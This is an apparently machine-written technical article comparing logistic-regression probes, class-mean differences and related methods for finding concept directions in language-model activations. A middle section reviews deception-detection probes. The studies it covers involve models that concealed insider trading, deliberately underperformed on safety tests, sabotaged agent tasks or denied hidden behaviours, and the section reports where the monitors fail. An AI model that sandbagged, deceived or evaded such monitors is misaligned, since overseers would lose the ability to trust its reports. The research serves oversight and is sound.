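# Logistic-regression probe directions and other ways to find feature directions in neural networks

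## What a probe direction is and what it is taken to show

A linear probe is a small classifier trained on a neural network's internal states to detect a concept, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. The classifier is usually logistic regression. Training it produces one weight for each coordinate of the internal state, and these weights form a vector. Many papers treat this vector as the direction in which the network represents the concept, but that inference can be wrong even when the probe classifies perfectly.

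Alain and Bengio introduced linear probes in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) to study what each intermediate layer of a network contributes. They found that classes became steadily easier to separate in deeper layers. This finding depends on how well the probes classified, not on the directions of their weight vectors.

### Activations and linear representation

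Most recent probing work concerns transformer language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer takes its input from these vectors through a linear map and adds its output to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token the residual stream. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector at one layer and one token position, so a 56-token conversation in a 32-layer model yields 1,792 activations.

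Since layers write by adding, it is natural to guess that a concept corresponds to a fixed vector, present in the sum when the concept is present in the text. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, put the guess as a formula:

$$x = \sum_i z_i a_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ in the text, and $a_i$ is that feature's vector. This is one form of the linear representation hypothesis. An early version came from word embeddings, in which the vector from "king" to "queen" roughly matched the vector from "man" to "woman".

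The linear representation hypothesis has become popular much faster than researchers have tested it. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that had used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. Many of the papers they classify assume the hypothesis to justify probes or similar tools. The strong version, that every feature is a direction, looks false because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Many cases support the weak version, that some features are directions, though the results depend a lot on how one describes the feature. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy for black versus white pieces but 99% for "my piece" versus "your piece".

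### From labelled examples to a vector

To train a probe, a researcher collects texts with and without the concept and labels them 1 and 0. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, built a deception probe from 306 true statements. Each statement appeared twice with its last five words removed, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. They probed only the tokens of the unfinished statement, since the instruction reveals the label.

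Logistic regression turns each activation into a score $w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the weight vector and $b$ is a single number, the intercept. The sigmoid function squeezes the score into a probability between 0 and 1:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

Training then looks for the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\sum_i \big[\, y_i \log p_i + (1 - y_i)\log(1 - p_i) \,\big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2$$

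where $y_i$ is the label of example $i$. The sum is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the probe gives high probability to the right labels and grows without limit for confident mistakes. The last term is the L2 penalty. Activations have so many coordinates that the two classes often separate perfectly, and without a penalty the weights would then grow for ever. The number $\lambda$ is the penalty strength. Bajwa and Poesio set it to 10, after rescaling every coordinate to zero mean and unit variance.

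The decision boundary is the set of activations with a score of zero, where the probability is exactly one half. For any two points $x_1$ and $x_2$ on the boundary, $w \cdot (x_1 - x_2) = 0$, so $w$ is perpendicular to the boundary. Changing the intercept shifts the boundary without rotating it. The vector $w$ is the logistic direction, along which the probe's score rises fastest. The derivation does not show that activations move in this direction when the concept changes.

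A simpler recipe needs no training. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative examples, and subtract:

$$d = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

The mean-difference direction $d$ is the difference between the mean activations of the two classes. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used it to look for a truth direction, and also tried a corrected version, $\Sigma^{-1} d$. Here $\Sigma$ is the within-class covariance, computed after subtracting from each activation the mean of its own class. The corrected vector is the Fisher direction from linear discriminant analysis. If activations scatter equally in all directions within each class, it points the same way as $d$.

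Researchers compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports low values for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers and ignoring sign: 0.069 between the mean-difference and logistic directions, 0.022 between mean-difference and Fisher, and 0.296 between Fisher and logistic. Two random vectors in that model's 4,096-dimensional residual stream would average about 0.01. All three directions still separated the classes cleanly.

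Good separation can't identify a unique direction, and neither can AUROC, the usual score for detectors. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, with 0.5 for chance. It depends only on how a direction orders the examples, and very different directions can order them equally well.

### Three meanings of "the direction the model uses"

Suppose a truth probe reaches 99% accuracy and its maker claims that the weight vector is the direction the model uses for truth. This could mean that the vector is the *encoding direction*, the direction in which the activation moves when the statement's truth changes and everything else stays fixed. It could mean that the vector is the *readout direction*, the weights a later part of the network uses to extract truth from the activation. Or it could mean that adding the vector to the activations while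 the model runs, which researchers call steering, changes the model's behavior.

A two-dimensional example shows how these differ, with each activation as a point (x, y). True statements are 1 higher in x than false ones, so the encoding direction of truth is (1, 0). Statements in familiar wording are 1 higher in both x and y than those in unfamiliar wording, so the encoding direction of familiarity is (1, 1). Familiarity varies independently of truth, which makes it a nuisance feature.

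Truth and familiar wording both raise the east coordinate, but only familiarity affects the north coordinate. A later layer can therefore read truth without error by subtracting north from east. The weights for this are (1, −1), at 45 degrees to truth's encoding direction. The weights for reading familiarity are (0, 1).

Suppose the network prints "TRUE" according to a score equal to the truth reading plus half the familiarity reading, as a model might if common phrasing made it more likely to agree. That score rises fastest along (1, −½), which is neither the encoding nor the readout direction. The table shows the effect of adding each vector, rescaled to length 1.

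| Vector added | Truth reading | Familiarity reading | Score for "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding direction of truth, (1, 0) | +1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |
| Readout direction of truth, (1, −1) | +1.41 | −0.71 | +1.06 |
| Steepest direction for the score, (1, −½) | +1.34 | −0.45 | +1.12 |
| Encoding direction of familiarity, (1, 1) | 0 | +0.71 | +0.35 |

Only the encoding direction of truth changes truth without changing familiarity. In the bottom row, adding familiarity makes the model more likely to print "TRUE" without changing the truth reading, so steering the output does not prove that a direction represents truth. Half of all vectors raise the score, because any vector within 90 degrees of the steepest direction does. Logistic regression on such points gives a probe direction that leans towards (1, −1), because cancelling familiarity helps it classify, while the class means differ by (1,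 0).

Several papers distinguish how a feature is encoded from how it is read out, but they use different terms. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, distinguish the vector perpendicular to a separating boundary from the vector that moves an activation to its opposite, and show that the two differ when another feature is not perpendicular to the first. Garg and Kleinberg's paper gives each feature a "representation vector" and a "probe vector". For accurate reading, a feature's probe vector must be nearly perpendicular to the representation vectors of *other* features, but it needn't be parallel to its own representation vector. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which every feature is readable although its own two vectors are almost perpendicular. This construction requires long vectors, however. If all the vectors have length close to 1 and the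 reading is accurate, a feature's two vectors must nearly coincide, so how much they differ in a real model is an empirical question.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) make a more basic objection to treating displacements and weights as the same thing. If the east axis is stretched tenfold, every eastward displacement grows tenfold, but a weight on that axis must shrink tenfold to give the same reading. Displacements and weights are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. A cosine between them is meaningful only after someone has chosen a geometry for the space.

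In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) associate each concept with two vectors, one tied to measurement and the other to intervention. An inner product built from the covariance of the model's output-word vectors converts one into the other. As Lee and colleagues point out, the theorems apply only to the last layer. Most probes use activations from middle layers.

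Other work relies on an assumption to equate the probe direction with the concept's own direction. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) states explicitly that if the directions of different concepts are nearly perpendicular, a well-trained classifier's weights will line up with the concept's own direction. In the graph-paper example, truth and familiarity are 45 degrees apart, so the conclusion fails.

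### Which meaning each use needs

Monitoring requires the least of a probe direction. The probe's score has to be accurate, including on new kinds of text, but it does not matter whether later layers use the same direction. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes at Google DeepMind to flag cyber-offensive prompts, and their findings informed probes that now run in Gemini. The model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Consulting a full language model only when the probe was unsure gave lower error than using the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. However, probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones.

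Steering requires a vector that changes behaviour, and changing only one concept requires the encoding direction in particular. A direction that works well for monitoring may not work for either purpose. Bajwa and Poesio found that the best detector and the best steering vector came from different methods for all three behaviours they studied. Logistic regression gave the best detector and the mean difference gave the best steering vector for two of the behaviours, and the reverse was true for the third.

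Erasure means removing a concept from the activations so that no linear probe can recover it. *LEACE* (2023) shows that a linear eraser achieves this exactly when it makes the covariance between the activations and the label zero. For a yes-or-no concept, that covariance is a multiple of the mean difference, so the eraser has to remove the mean difference. Projecting out a probe's weight vector leaves the class means apart unless that vector points along the mean difference, and a new probe can then find the concept again. People still often use one vector for several purposes. In well-known work on refusal, a chatbot's tendency to decline requests, Arditi and colleagues added a mean-difference vector to activations in one experiment and projected it out in another. Yao and colleagues accept both operations as valid but object to counting them as evidence about the same thing.

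Explaining how the network reaches its output is the most demanding use of a probe direction, because it requires knowing the weights that later layers actually apply, and a probe's high accuracy doesn't reveal them. The probe may have picked up something that only accompanies the concept, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that later layers may never use the property at all. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a test by Elazar and colleagues, who removed the directions a probe had found and measured how much the model's performance changed. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into smaller features and ranked them by alignment with the probe and by influence on the model's answers. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%.

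Researchers now find feature directions mainly by four methods. Two are logistic regression and the difference between class means. The third is to train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few vectors in a large dictionary. Each of its units, or latents, has an encoder vector that detects a feature and a decoder vector that adds it to the reconstruction, so the readout and encoding directions are separate. The fourth is to intervene on the network and keep the directions that change its output.

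People who use probe directions disagree about whether accurate detection is any evidence of where a model represents a concept. They also disagree about how much it matters that the logistic-regression direction changes with the penalty, the scaling and the class balance. Two other disputes are whether labelled data can ever separate a concept from whatever accompanies it, and how far a change in the model's output settles where the model represents the concept.

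## The case for the logistic-regression direction

Most people who train a probe want to detect a concept in activations that also carry many other things. Subtracting one class average from the other ignores how activations vary within each class. Logistic regression accounts for that variation, and under one textbook assumption it gives the best detector possible with a single direction.

### Why the best detector leans away from the mean difference

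Assume that the activations of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and that the two distributions have different means but the same covariance $\Sigma$. Let $\pi$ be the proportion of positive examples. By Bayes' rule, the log odds that an activation $x$ is positive are

$$\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} - \tfrac12 (x-\mu^+)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu^+) + \tfrac12 (x-\mu^-)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu^-)$$

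Multiplying out the brackets produces the term $\tfrac12 x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$ twice, with opposite signs. These cancel, and the rest is linear in $x$:

$$(\Sigma^{-1} d)\cdot x + \text{constant}$$

where $d$ is the mean difference. Logistic regression assumes log odds of the form $w \cdot x + b$, which is exactly right here. With enough data and no penalty, the fitted weights therefore approach $\Sigma^{-1}d$, the Fisher direction. Owen and Roediger (2014), in *The sign of the logistic regression coefficient*, cite this as a standard result. If the two classes had different covariances, the quadratic terms would not cancel and no linear probe could match the true log odds.

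The same direction also maximises AUROC. Pick a random positive and a random negative example and score both with weights $w$. The difference between their scores is Gaussian, with mean $w \cdot d$ and variance $2\,w^\top \Sigma w$. AUROC is the probability that this difference is above zero, so

$$\text{AUROC}(w) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{w\cdot d}{\sqrt{w^\top \Sigma w}}\right)$$

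where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The second fraction is a signal-to-noise ratio: the gap between the class means along $w$, divided by the spread within a class. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, give the short proof of where it peaks. Substituting $u = \Sigma^{1/2}w$ turns the ratio into the dot product of $\Sigma^{-1/2}d$ with a vector of length 1. That is largest when the two are parallel, which means $w$ is a multiple of $\Sigma^{-1}d$.

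The Fisher direction can perform much better than the mean difference. In the two-dimensional example, truth moves activations along (1, 0) and familiar wording moves them along (1, 1). If familiarity varies continuously with variance 1 and each coordinate has independent noise of variance 0.1, scoring along the mean difference, (1, 0), gives an AUROC of 0.75. Scoring along the Fisher direction, which is proportional to (1, −0.91) and about 42 degrees away, gives 0.95.

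Real activations need not be Gaussian, but a weaker guarantee survives without that assumption. Owen and Roediger proved that the logistic direction always makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with the mean difference, provided that the classes overlap, no coordinate is redundant and the fit has no penalty. At the best fit the derivatives of the loss are zero, which gives

$$n_1(\bar x_1 - \bar x) = \sum_i p_i\,(x_i - \bar x)$$

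Here $n_1$ is the number of positive examples, $\bar x_1$ is their mean, $\bar x$ is the overall mean and $p_i$ is the fitted probability for example $i$. The left side is a positive multiple of $d$. If we take the dot product of both sides with $w$, the right side is positive because examples with higher scores have higher fitted probabilities. Therefore $w \cdot d > 0$.

The overlap condition often fails for language models, and the unpenalised fit then doesn't exist. With an L2 penalty the fit does exist, and taking the dot product with $w$ adds $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$ to the right side. This term is also positive, so the conclusion holds for the probes people train in practice.

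This guarantee is modest, because even an angle of 86 degrees would satisfy it. That angle corresponds to the average cosine of 0.069 between the mean-difference and logistic directions in Llama-3.1-8B.

### Weights and displacements in different coordinates

An angle of 86 degrees looks like strong disagreement, but how much it means depends on the coordinates. Yao and colleagues' example of a stretched axis is one case of a general rule. Suppose a researcher re-expresses every activation $x$ as $Ax$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix. The class means become $A\mu^+$ and $A\mu^-$, so the mean difference becomes $Ad$. A probe that is to give every example the same score as before needs new weights $w'$ with $w' \cdot Ax = w \cdot x$ for every $x$. The only solution is

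$$w' = (A^{-1})^\top w$$

So displacements change by $A$ and weights change by its inverse transpose. The weights belong to the dual of the space that contains the data. Displacements and weights change differently if $A$ stretches the axes, but identically if $A$ is a rotation, because a rotation is its own inverse transpose.

The angle between the readout and encoding directions depends on how the axes are scaled. For truth, the readout direction $w = (1, -1)$ and the encoding direction $d = (1, 0)$ have a cosine of 0.71. Stretching the north axis tenfold changes $w$ to $(1, -0.1)$ and leaves $d$ unchanged, which raises the cosine to 0.995. Stretching the east axis tenfold instead changes $w$ to $(0.1, -1)$ and $d$ to $(10, 0)$, which lowers the cosine to 0.10. The probe gives every example the same score in all three cases. The dot product $w \cdot d$ also stays the same, so Owen and Roediger's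 guarantee about its sign holds in any coordinates.

This gives the trained probe an advantage over the mean difference as a detector. Under the change of coordinates, $\Sigma$ becomes $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the Fisher direction becomes

$$(A\Sigma A^\top)^{-1}Ad = (A^{-1})^\top \Sigma^{-1}d$$

which is how weights should change. The Fisher classifier therefore ranks examples identically in every coordinate system. The mean difference does not have this property when someone uses it as a set of weights. Its scores change from $d \cdot x$ to $Ad \cdot Ax$, which can put the examples in a different order. Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance, a routine step before probing, is one such change. The mean difference is the optimal detector only if the chosen coordinates happen to make the within-class scatter equal in all directions (or if $d$ happens to lie along one of the scatter's own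 axes).

Logistic regression shares the Fisher direction's invariance only when it is fitted without a penalty, because an L2 penalty depends on the size of the weights in the chosen coordinates.

In coordinates where $\Sigma$ is the identity matrix, the Fisher direction and the mean difference are the same vector. A low cosine between them in the original coordinates therefore reflects the shape of the scatter and is not evidence that the two methods have found different concepts.

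### Comparing probes by their scores

A fairer comparison weights the dot product by the covariance of the data, $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$, which this time includes the difference between the classes:

$$\cos_\Sigma(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, u}\,\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, v}}$$

This is the correlation between the scores that probes $u$ and $v$ give to the same examples. It is the same in every coordinate system, and it gives no importance to weights on directions in which the data barely vary.

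Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes in Llama-3.3-70B on several kinds of truth and lying. Most pairs of probes had an ordinary cosine near zero. Yet a probe trained on definitions reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, while one trained on sycophantic lies, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user, reached only 0.60 on definitions. The activations had an effective dimensionality under 200 in a space of 8,192 dimensions. Differences between the weight vectors in the other dimensions lowered the ordinary cosine without much affecting the probes' scores.

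Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte then tested the covariance-weighted cosine on 24 datasets: ten on truthfulness, six on gender classification and eight on general language tasks such as sentiment and topic classification. They trained a probe on each dataset and compared it with a reference probe trained on half of another dataset from the same group. They measured the first probe's AUROC on the other half. The table gives the R² of a straight-line prediction of this AUROC from each cosine, which is the share of the variation in AUROC that the line accounts for.

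| Model and task | Covariance-weighted cosine | Ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

Three other layers of the 70B model gave values between 0.96 and 0.99. The weighting needs the full covariance matrix. When it used only the variance of each coordinate, R² fell to 0.44 for truthfulness in the 70B model and to 0.002 for the general language tasks, so rescaling the coordinates does not fix the ordinary cosine.

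The Gaussian formula explains why a probe's AUROC on the new data is nearly linear in its covariance-weighted cosine with the Fisher direction. Both rise along S-shaped curves as the probe's signal-to-noise ratio $s$ on that data increases, and the curves bend in almost the same way. The AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$, and the cosine is close to $s/\sqrt{4+s^2}$ when the classes lie far apart.

The law weakens when the reference is a mean-difference probe, with R² falling to 0.79. This adds little to the earlier derivation as evidence against the mean difference, because the covariance-weighted cosine measures how closely a probe's scores agree with those of the reference. If the reference is not the best detector, agreement with it is a poorer guide to detection. The calculation also needs labelled examples from the new data, and anyone who has those can measure the AUROC directly. It is mainly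 useful for showing that two probes with nearly perpendicular weight vectors can be almost the same detector.

### How trained probes do at detecting deception

Logistic probes also have a good practical record. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained them at OpenAI on GPT-4o activations. With enough labelled data, the probes detected the model's wrong answers to factual questions much better than the model did when asked directly. The performance of a direction found without labels, the main axis of variation among differences between activations, levelled off below that of asking the model directly.

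Deception is harder, because researchers rarely have examples of the deception they most want to catch. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on unfinished statements under honest and deceptive instructions, a design that Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe also follows. Cutting the statements short should make the probe learn the intention to deceive instead of the falsity of a particular claim. They then tested the probe on much more complex cases, including a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately underperformed on a safety test. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUROC was above 0.96.

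The original paper also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses while falsely flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at the UK's AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026) and could match that figure only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code set the alarm threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the detector scores a response by averaging over its tokens. With the threshold corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

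Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared logistic, mean-difference and autoencoder-based probes. They trained each probe on 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested it on four other kinds of lie. The table gives the probes' AUROCs for Gemma-2-27B. The last column is for a logistic probe trained on half of the test dataset, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive.

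| Lie | Logistic | Mean difference | Logistic on autoencoder latents | Logistic, trained on the same kind of lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Wrong multiple-choice answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it has hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

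The logistic probe clearly beat the mean difference only on the first kind of lie. Its lead there was larger in a second model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.44 in the deeper of the two layers tested. Autoencoder latents did about as well as the raw activations. On the other three kinds of lie, every probe trained on the general dataset was near chance or below it, so the choice of method hardly mattered. An AUROC of 0.35 means the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Moustafa and colleagues did not run significance tests, and differences of a few hundredths may be noise.

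The last column suggests that the information was often available and that the probes had learned the wrong direction for it. Natarajan and colleagues found a clearer case of this in Gemma-2-9B. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' recipe averaged 0.689 over ten deception datasets, ranging from 0.374 to 0.984, while logistic probes trained on each dataset's own examples reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. When Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer for 2.7%.

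Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, came closer to identifying why a probe can fail to transfer. They trained a logistic probe in Llama-3.1-8B on lies told during role-play. It scored 0.606 on deliberate underperformance, while a probe trained on that behaviour scored 0.869. They then retrained the role-play probe on the same examples, restricting it to about 14 of the 100 directions in which the role-play activations varied most, and its score rose to 0.832. They chose those directions using labels from the target behaviour, so the restricted probe is not a usable detector. But the result shows that the role-play data contained a direction that would have transferred, and that ordinary logistic regression found a different one.

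Supporters of trained probes can answer that the remedy is broader training data, and there is good evidence for this. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on ordinary truths scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, but a single logistic probe trained on all the domains did about as well on each domain as the best probe specialized for it. The team had first compared mean-difference, Fisher and logistic probes, and chose logistic because it transferred best. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts and detected sabotage by AI agents with an AUROC of 0.987, slightly better than the best language-model monitors that saw only the agents' actions. However, their strongest probe was a small transformer that reads many layers and tokens at once, so it has no single direction to interpret.

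A detector with a high AUROC can still be of limited use when false alarms have to be rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a linear probe that detects falsified statements by AI agents. The probe caught 56.8% of cases when false alarms were allowed on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the limit was 1%.

Thresholds may also fail to carry over to new models. Cooney and colleagues applied Goldowsky-Dill's method to models they had trained to hide a behaviour and deny it. They trained a new probe for each model and set its threshold on ordinary text. Median balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on lies and on honest answers) fell from 0.85 on lies told under instruction to 0.52 on the trained denials, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probes still ranked lies above honest answers fairly often, even though their thresholds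 no longer separated the two.

### A good detector need not be an encoding direction

The mathematical case for the logistic direction applies only to reading a feature from activations. Even if the Gaussian assumption holds exactly and the probe has unlimited data, its weights are $\Sigma^{-1}d$, which must be multiplied by $\Sigma$ to recover the displacement $d$. Adding the weights themselves to an activation generally moves it in a different direction from $d$. In the two-dimensional example, adding (1, −0.91) lowers the north coordinate, which truth does not affect.

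Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found a similar gap between detection and control. In the 70B model, the first direction they extracted by training on all domains together classified examples with accuracies from 0.85 to 1.00, depending on the domain. They then used the same method to extract directions in Llama-3.1-8B and steered the model with them on 1,024 factual questions, measuring the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one domain raised this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the test favours directions learned from factual statements, since the general direction was also trained on sycophancy. One explanation they offer is that training on all domains blends several domain-specific directions into a vector that separates true from false in every domain, although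 only the individual directions influence the model's answers.

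## The case for the difference between class means

Training sets a probe's weights partly to cancel other variation in the activations, which turns them away from the encoding direction. Taking the difference between class means involves no such cancelling. Brain-imaging researchers made this argument years before anyone applied it to language models, because they worried that a surgeon who confused the weights with the encoding direction might cut in the wrong place.

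### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) examines classifiers that infer a person's mental state from scalp electrodes or brain scans. These classifiers can give a large weight to a sensor that records nothing about the task, although neuroscientists often took a large weight as evidence that the nearby tissue was involved. Suppose one sensor records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and a second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal, so the best weights are (1, −1), which are equal in size.

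Haufe and colleagues call such weights a *filter*, because they amplify the signal and suppress everything else. The *pattern* is the vector of the signal's strength and sign at each sensor, here (1, 0). In the terms used so far, a filter is a readout direction and a pattern is an encoding direction.

The irrelevant sensor can even have the larger weight. In their second example the class means differ by 3 on the first sensor and by nothing on the second, and the within-class covariance is

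$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

The best weights are proportional to (1, 2). The second sensor alone has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class label, but combining it with the first raises the correlation from 0.83 to 0.92 because the noise in the two sensors is correlated.

A short calculation converts a filter into a pattern. Let $s = w \cdot x$ be the probe's score, and write each activation as a multiple of some vector $a$ plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the score:

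$$x = a\,s + \varepsilon$$

(Both $x$ and $s$ have their means subtracted.) Taking the covariance of each side with $s$ gives $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}\,w = a\,\mathrm{Var}(s)$, where $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ is the covariance of all the data. Only one vector satisfies this, and its direction is

$$a \propto \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, w$$

So the pattern is proportional to the covariance times the weights. If $w$ is the Fisher direction, the within-class covariance gives the same direction as $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$, because the extra term in $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$, multiplied by $w$, only adds a multiple of the mean difference. In the second example, $\Sigma$ times (1, 2) is (0.42, 0), which correctly leaves out the second sensor.

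Haufe and colleagues tested the conversion on 100 simulated datasets with 64 sensors. The signal made up 10% of each recording, a distractor 60% and random noise 30%. The weights of an unpenalised classifier had a correlation of 0.44 with the true pattern, and those of penalised classifiers had a correlation of 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. After conversion, the correlations were all between 0.96 and 0.99. Before conversion, every classifier put large weights on a corner of the sensor grid that contained the distractor but no signal. These weights were so stable across datasets that they would have passed a significance test.

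Real recordings allowed an independent check, because physics limits how the voltages from a single source in the brain can vary across the scalp. The team extracted five rhythms from brain recordings of a person resting with closed eyes. The best single-source fits to the rhythms' patterns had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, while those to the filters reached only 0.27 to 0.56.

The conversion has a weakness, however. It finds whatever varies with the probe's score, so a poor probe gives a poor pattern. The remedy is to leave out the probe and use the label $y$ in place of the score. For a yes-or-no label with a proportion $\pi$ of positives,

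$$\mathrm{Cov}(x, y) = \pi(1-\pi)\, d$$

which is the mean difference multiplied by a constant. In the simulations this covariance recovered the true pattern as well as the converted weights did.

### Truth among other features

Marks and Tegmark made the corresponding argument for language models. In their case, as in the earlier one of truth and familiar wording, the direction of a nuisance feature is not perpendicular to the truth direction, so logistic regression tilts its weights away from the nuisance feature. This happens even if the classes separate perfectly, because unpenalised training then approaches the boundary with the widest margin, and tilting widens the margin.

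Marks and Tegmark illustrated this with hypothetical data, but the superposition hypothesis gives a general reason to expect such angles. Under this hypothesis, a network has more features than dimensions, so its feature directions can't all be perpendicular.

The mean difference avoids the tilt, and the proof takes two lines. Single out the concept in the linear model of an activation:

$$x = c\,a + \sum_j z_j a_j$$

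Here $c$ is the strength of the concept, $a$ is its encoding direction, and the sum covers every other feature, including noise. Averaging over each class and subtracting gives

$$d = \big(\mathbb{E}[c \mid +] - \mathbb{E}[c \mid -]\big)\,a \;+\; \sum_j \big(\mathbb{E}[z_j \mid +] - \mathbb{E}[z_j \mid -]\big)\,a_j$$

If every nuisance feature has the same average in both classes, each term in the sum is zero and $d$ is a multiple of $a$. This holds for any number of features, any angles between them, and any shape of distribution, even if a nuisance feature varies more in one class than in the other. But the proof assumes that the concept adds the same vector to every activation. If that vector changes from text to text, $d$ is the average change, which may not fit any particular text well.

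Marks and Tegmark took $d$ as the candidate truth direction. They classified new examples from the training distribution with the corrected version, $\Sigma^{-1}d$, but used $d$ itself on other datasets, where the covariance might differ. On those datasets, $d$ was about as accurate as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, but less accurate in the 7-billion version. It has no general advantage in detection, since Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found that logistic probes transferred best. Marks and Tegmark's stronger evidence for $d$ comes from interventions on the model.

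### A worked example

Suppose the concept has encoding direction $u = (1, 0)$ and takes the values +1 and −1 equally often. A nuisance feature with mean 0 and variance 4 has encoding direction $v = (0.5, 0.87)$, at 60 degrees to $u$. Each coordinate also has independent noise of variance 0.25.

The class means are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the mean difference is (2, 0), exactly along $u$. The within-class covariance is

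$$\Sigma = 4\,vv^\top + 0.25\,I = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 1.73 \\ 1.73 & 3.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

and $\Sigma^{-1}d$ is proportional to (3.25, −1.73). The Fisher direction therefore lies 28 degrees from $u$, on the side away from the nuisance feature. At 30 degrees it would be perpendicular to $v$ and would cancel the nuisance feature completely. The independent noise makes it best to stop slightly short of that.

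If we write a step as a multiple of $u$ plus a multiple of $v$, the coefficient of $u$ is the change in the concept and the coefficient of $v$ is the change in the nuisance feature.

| | Mean-difference direction, (1, 0) | Fisher direction, (0.88, −0.47) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC as a detector | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Change in the concept after a step of length 1 | +1.00 | +1.15 |
| Change in the nuisance feature after the same step | 0 | −0.54 |

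The Fisher direction is a much better detector, but adding it to an activation changes the nuisance feature as well as the concept. A step that moves the concept from −1 to +1 lowers the nuisance feature by 0.94, nearly half its standard deviation. If the nuisance feature were the formality of the text, an edit meant to make statements true would also make them less formal.

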